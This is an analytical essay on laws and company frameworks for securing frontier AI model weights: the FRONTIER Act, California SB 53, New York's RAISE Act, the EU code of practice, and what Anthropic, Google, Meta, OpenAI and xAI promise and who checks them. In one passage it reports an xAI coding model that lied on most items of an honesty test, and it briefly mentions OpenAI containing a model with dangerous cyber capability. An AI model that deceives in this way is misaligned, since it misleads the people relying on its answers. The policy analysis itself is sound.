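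In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they followed it with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, which suggests that the sponsors did not intend the word "new" to spare existing laws.

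The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter on weights than the state laws it would displace. It would require large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of "nonpublic model weights", which plainly includes the weights of a model sold online if the developer keeps the weights private. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, including the part on weights. Developers would need an independent compliance audit every year. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

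The bill also defines a large developer differently, as a company that over three years has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could fall below the states' revenue threshold and still be covered by this bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, but it could also give supporters of a binding standard much of what they want on weight security, depending on how strictly the official writes the minimum requirements.

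The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text still to come. The revision calls for "floor preemption", which would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Democrats will control the House from January. If the revised bill keeps the July provisions on weights, the California and New York clauses would be weaker than the federal rules. New York could keep a law like its original RAISE text only if it counted as more protective than the federal minimum, and it is not yet clear who would decide that.

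### Whether anyone can write a workable security standard

All of these proposals for a minimum standard face the objection that no company can reliably keep out a determined intelligence service. RAND judged in 2024 that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. If a law required companies to prevent every theft, even the most careful developer might break it, and a company that expected to fail would have little reason to spend more on security.

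The objection rules out requiring developers to guarantee that their security will succeed, but it does not rule out a duty of care. SB 1047 required only "reasonable" protection, even against sophisticated attackers.

Opponents can still object that "reasonable" is too vague. A court would decide what it meant only after a theft, when every missed precaution looks obvious, and companies would not know beforehand how much security was enough. This problem is serious at the top of RAND's scale, where even specialists disagree about what would work, and smaller further down. A legislature could require protection against criminal groups and dishonest employees, but only a plan for defending against the most capable nation-states. It could also let an agency update the details, which would address much of Bailey's concern about speed.

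The European Union has a more specific text than either American state. Its binding AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide cybersecurity, and its threshold of 10^25 computing operations is a tenth of the American one. The Act gives little detail on how to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds that detail in a chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025.

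According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, to prevent theft and unauthorized access or release. The measures depend on a "Security Goal" that the developer specifies. As summarized by the Dutch organization ALLAI (2025), they include reducing the risk that intruders exploit vulnerabilities, preventing unauthorized network access, protecting unreleased model parameters (weights) and guarding against insiders. Developers must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and CSIS lists this separately from incidents that cause death or injury.

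Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. California requires disclosure but imposes no equivalent duty. A developer that follows a weak framework of its own complies with SB 53, but in Europe it would still have to show that its security was adequate.

The code is less demanding than this comparison might suggest. Developers help set the goal against which their own measures are judged, much as they write their own frameworks in California, and "adequate" is no more precise than "reasonable". The code does add a list of things that every signatory has to address, which gives a regulator a starting point, but it does not set a minimum level of protection against any particular attacker.

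Weight security may also be easier to agree on than the rest of frontier AI regulation. CSIS found some form of security measure in eight of the nine frameworks it examined, from the vetoed SB 1047 to voluntary commitments that companies negotiated themselves. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, but CSIS singles out the bill's mandatory shutdown powers and its duties on companies that supply computing power. A legislature could leave those out and still require reasonable protection for weights. The agreement doesn't extend to the level of security, since most of the frameworks require developers to have security measures without specifying how strong they must be.

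## What published frameworks show and who checks them

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all published documents on how they manage catastrophic risk, and all of the documents address the security of model weights. Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, readers can learn which protections the companies are willing to name, but it is much harder to learn which attackers those protections would stop. Outsiders can verify very little of what the companies write. Supporters of disclosure had hoped that such documents would show the public what companies do and hold the companies to it.

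Developers were already publishing safety policies before SB 53 applied. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists weight security among the elements they share. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 framework that month, it wrote that the law formalizes what responsible companies already did and "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The first year under SB 53 therefore mainly tests what a legal duty adds to voluntary publication.

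### What the developers promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and a public summary for the European code of practice, gives the most concrete list of measures. OpenAI commits to encrypting weights in storage and in transit, monitoring them continuously, and controlling access with steps such as detailed logging and approval by more than one person. It also screens staff and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. But the framework claims no security level and names only insiders as attackers, so a reader cannot tell whether these measures are meant to stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or both.

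Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The levels are based on RAND's scale, which ranks security by the attackers it can stop. For a model that could severely increase the harm from cyberattacks or from biological or chemical weapons, the framework recommends "Security Level 2+", which Google added to the scale. This level combines RAND's SL2 with defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples include background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The framework recommends level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

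Even so, the two companies are hard to rank. Google waits until level 3 to mention measures to stop one person from gaining access alone, while OpenAI already lists approval by several people among its access controls. Google also follows the goals of RAND's levels but does not commit to the measures RAND suggested for reaching them.

Google explains why it recommends no more than level 2+ for models that are dangerous in cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but argues that higher levels would hinder innovation and are "likely not warranted", given automated defenses and "social adaptation as a response to exfiltration". Disclosure is useful because it lets outsiders dispute this reasoning. One weakness is that society can adapt to a theft only if it knows about it, and neither state law requires a company to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

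Google's reasoning about biological and chemical weapons has a similar gap. Google expects the model to help mainly people with low or medium resources, who are unlikely to be able to steal the weights themselves. But a more capable thief could sell the weights to these people or post them online.

xAI (2026) names three measures in its current framework: encryption of weights, access based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers. It says it bases its security on NIST 800-171, a federal standard for organizations that handle sensitive government information. It also promises to maintain a "documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it defends against, including state-sponsored ones. The framework does not reproduce that goal, so a reader knows which kinds of attackers xAI has considered but not how well it expects to resist them.

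Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases protection on how dangerous a model is. If releasing a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will tighten access to the weights and add protections against tampering and theft. For the most dangerous models, which reach the higher "critical" threshold, it promises to prevent tampering and theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

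Meta considers very strict limits on access to weights "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more of the team to work with the model. It says it will continue developing a critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk. Its reports on individual models are supposed to include an overview of weight security, so some of the detail may appear there.

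Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers the protection of weights. Anthropic keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic's earlier *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its defenses under that policy, which include limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorize access to weights. These defenses are aimed at non-state attackers.

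The table compares what the five companies have published. The Anthropic row describes the voluntary report from May 2025, not the company's SB 53 framework.

| Developer | Measures named | Attackers considered | Level, standard or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (voluntary report) | Limits on outgoing data; authorization by two people | Non-state attackers | The company's own "ASL-3" standard |
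| Google DeepMind | Examples for level 2+ include background checks, an insider risk team and threat hunting | At level 2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Levels 2+, 3 and 4, based on RAND's scale |
| Meta | Tighter access to weights at the two higher risk thresholds | Internal and external threats, in general terms | At the critical threshold, only what is feasible and commercially practicable |
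| OpenAI | Encryption, monitoring, approval by several people, logging, restricted outgoing traffic | Insiders; no outside attacker named | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 |
| xAI | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | Insiders, non-state groups and state-sponsored attackers | NIST 800-171 and SOC 2; a Security Goal the framework does not reproduce |

The passages on weights in the OpenAI, Google and xAI documents are written in general terms and show no marked redactions. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify what it redacts, but not detail it left out from the start. New York may be stricter about this from January, since its law requires a description "in detail".

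Neither OpenAI nor xAI has expressly limited its protection of model weights to the period before launch, so the undefined word "unreleased" has mattered less than it might have. OpenAI uses the word in a heading, but the promise underneath covers "model weights" without qualification. xAI likewise promises to encrypt "model weights".

### What an outsider can check

Statements about outside certification are the easiest to check. OpenAI says it holds ISO 27001 certification, which means an accredited body has examined how it manages information security. OpenAI and xAI cite SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. A customer can usually ask for such a report under a confidentiality agreement. Neither kind of review measures whether a particular attacker could steal the weights. A company can also limit a review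 to some of its systems, so a reader would need to know whether it covered the computers that hold the weights.

Anyone can also compare successive versions of a framework. But only someone with inside access can see whether OpenAI really requires several approvals, or whether xAI's monitoring would catch a large transfer.

Breaches of other promises are easier to find. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In 2025, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. The Midas Project could challenge this because both the limit and the score were public.

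None of Gallagher's cases concerns weights. That could mean companies protect their weights as promised, or that outsiders cannot tell when they don't. Developers publish no figures on weight security comparable to a test score, so the lack of known breaches is weak evidence that companies are keeping their promises.

### Promises that changed in 2026

xAI made the clearest change to a promise about weight security. In the framework it published just before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) claimed that its security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The version of 30 June 2026 drops that claim and adds the Security Goal and the federal standard. The new text covers more kinds of attackers and gives an auditor more to work with, but it no longer promises a result. Under the old text, a theft by an ordinary criminal group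 would have been strong evidence that xAI's statement was wrong. Under the new one, xAI could lose its weights to the same group and still have done everything it promised.

xAI's June framework replaces a promised result with a promised process, which looks like a material change. SB 53 requires developers to justify such changes publicly. The June document neither lists its changes nor justifies them, although the law does not say that the justification must appear in the framework itself. A reader without the December version could easily miss the change. Anthropic expected the law to prevent developers from quietly weakening their commitments in this way.

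Google, by contrast, raised its recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities from level 2 to level 2+ on 17 April 2026. Its list of changes gives the reason as protection against non-state actors and insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the higher standard but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The post adds that this was the first version Google published without a press release.

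The Google revision is the best evidence so far that promises have improved under SB 53, but it does not show that the law caused the improvement or that the weights became safer. Google says its security may often exceed the recommended levels, so it may have changed the document without changing its practice. European rules also pushed companies to write more. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI's "Security Goal" is a term from the European code, and OpenAI's headings closely follow the code's list of security subjects.

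Other revisions weakened commitments that were not specifically about theft. In an earlier version of its framework, Meta said it would "stop development" of a model whose critical risks it could not mitigate. The new version allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", although Meta describes it as more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Gallagher reports that in February Anthropic dropped its voluntary policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify this change because the law's rule on justifying changes applies only to the framework it mandates.

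A model's capabilities may do more than a disclosure law to make a company spend on security. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and paused some internal work on it until stronger controls were ready. OpenAI said its new safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These safeguards may have been more about containing the model than preventing theft, but they show how expensive serious security can be and why a company might prefer not to promise a particular level of it.

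### What the state could enforce

Because a developer must comply with its own framework, the exact wording matters. OpenAI writes that model weights "are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)". If investigators found an unencrypted copy on an OpenAI server, the attorney general would have a straightforward case. A case would be harder to build on OpenAI's statement that it "may" monitor and log how it grants access to model parameters.

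Google could fall short of security level 2+ without breaking its framework. Under the framework, a model can proceed if its security reaches the recommended level or if Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate. One ground for that judgment is that competitors protect similar models no better. Google also says that its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them, which is a reasonable point about competition.

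Gallagher calls Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and says it sets out risk tiers without binding the company to particular safeguards. Gallagher is criticizing the framework as a whole, not its treatment of weight security in particular. If Anthropic promised two-person authorization only in its voluntary documents, California could not penalize it for abandoning the practice. The state could still act if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following it, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

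The GovAI post welcomes Google's apparent decision not to write a separate compliance document. Using a single document makes a company's more detailed commitments subject to the law, but it also gives the company a reason to add exceptions like Google's.

### Who checks

Most checking happens inside the companies. At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk oversee access to the weights of the most dangerous models. The company is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they choose. Every report, including any about poorly protected weights, will ultimately go to those same two officials and an internal governance team.

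xAI's December framework let employees report breaches anonymously and promised them protection from retaliation. The June version mentions only "employee escalation" as one way of identifying incidents, although SB 53 protects some employees regardless. OpenAI will assess its framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the framework, it promises to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem, but only for the purposes of the European code.

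California has no audit requirement to make up for this. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 "partial" for security because the law requires developers to describe their cybersecurity without specifying which threats they must consider. It rates the law lower for accountability, partly because no independent auditor has to check the developers. The attorney general therefore depends largely on whistleblowers and journalists. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. However, they are unlikely to know about a theft the company has kept to itself. Thieves who only study or sell a copy of the weights may never cause an injury that anyone can trace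 to it, so weights may have been stolen even if no thefts are reported.

Two of the regulated companies now favor stronger rules. OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53, including by "strengthening cybersecurity protections throughout the model-development lifecycle", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for federal rules would close the largest gap in the state reporting rules by counting any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt.

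New York is building more enforcement capacity. Its new office, DIGIT, opened a register of developers in November 2026, and the attorney general's AI unit will enforce the RAISE Act from January. The register will help the state identify which companies the law covers, but officials won't be able to tell from registration alone whether a company's weights are secure. They would need to inspect the company's systems or records, or hear from someone who had.

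Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company), have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported this month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before anyone has settled what they should measure. They could examine weight security if the standards include it, but the commitment is voluntary and gives California and New York no right to see the results.

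The value of an audit also depends on the standard it uses. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Gallagher prefers the model of financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Weight security is better prepared for audits against an outside standard than most areas of AI safety, because RAND's scale already defines levels of protection by the attackers each should stop. An auditor could test a company against one of those levels, but a law, a contract or the company itself would first have to specify which level applied.
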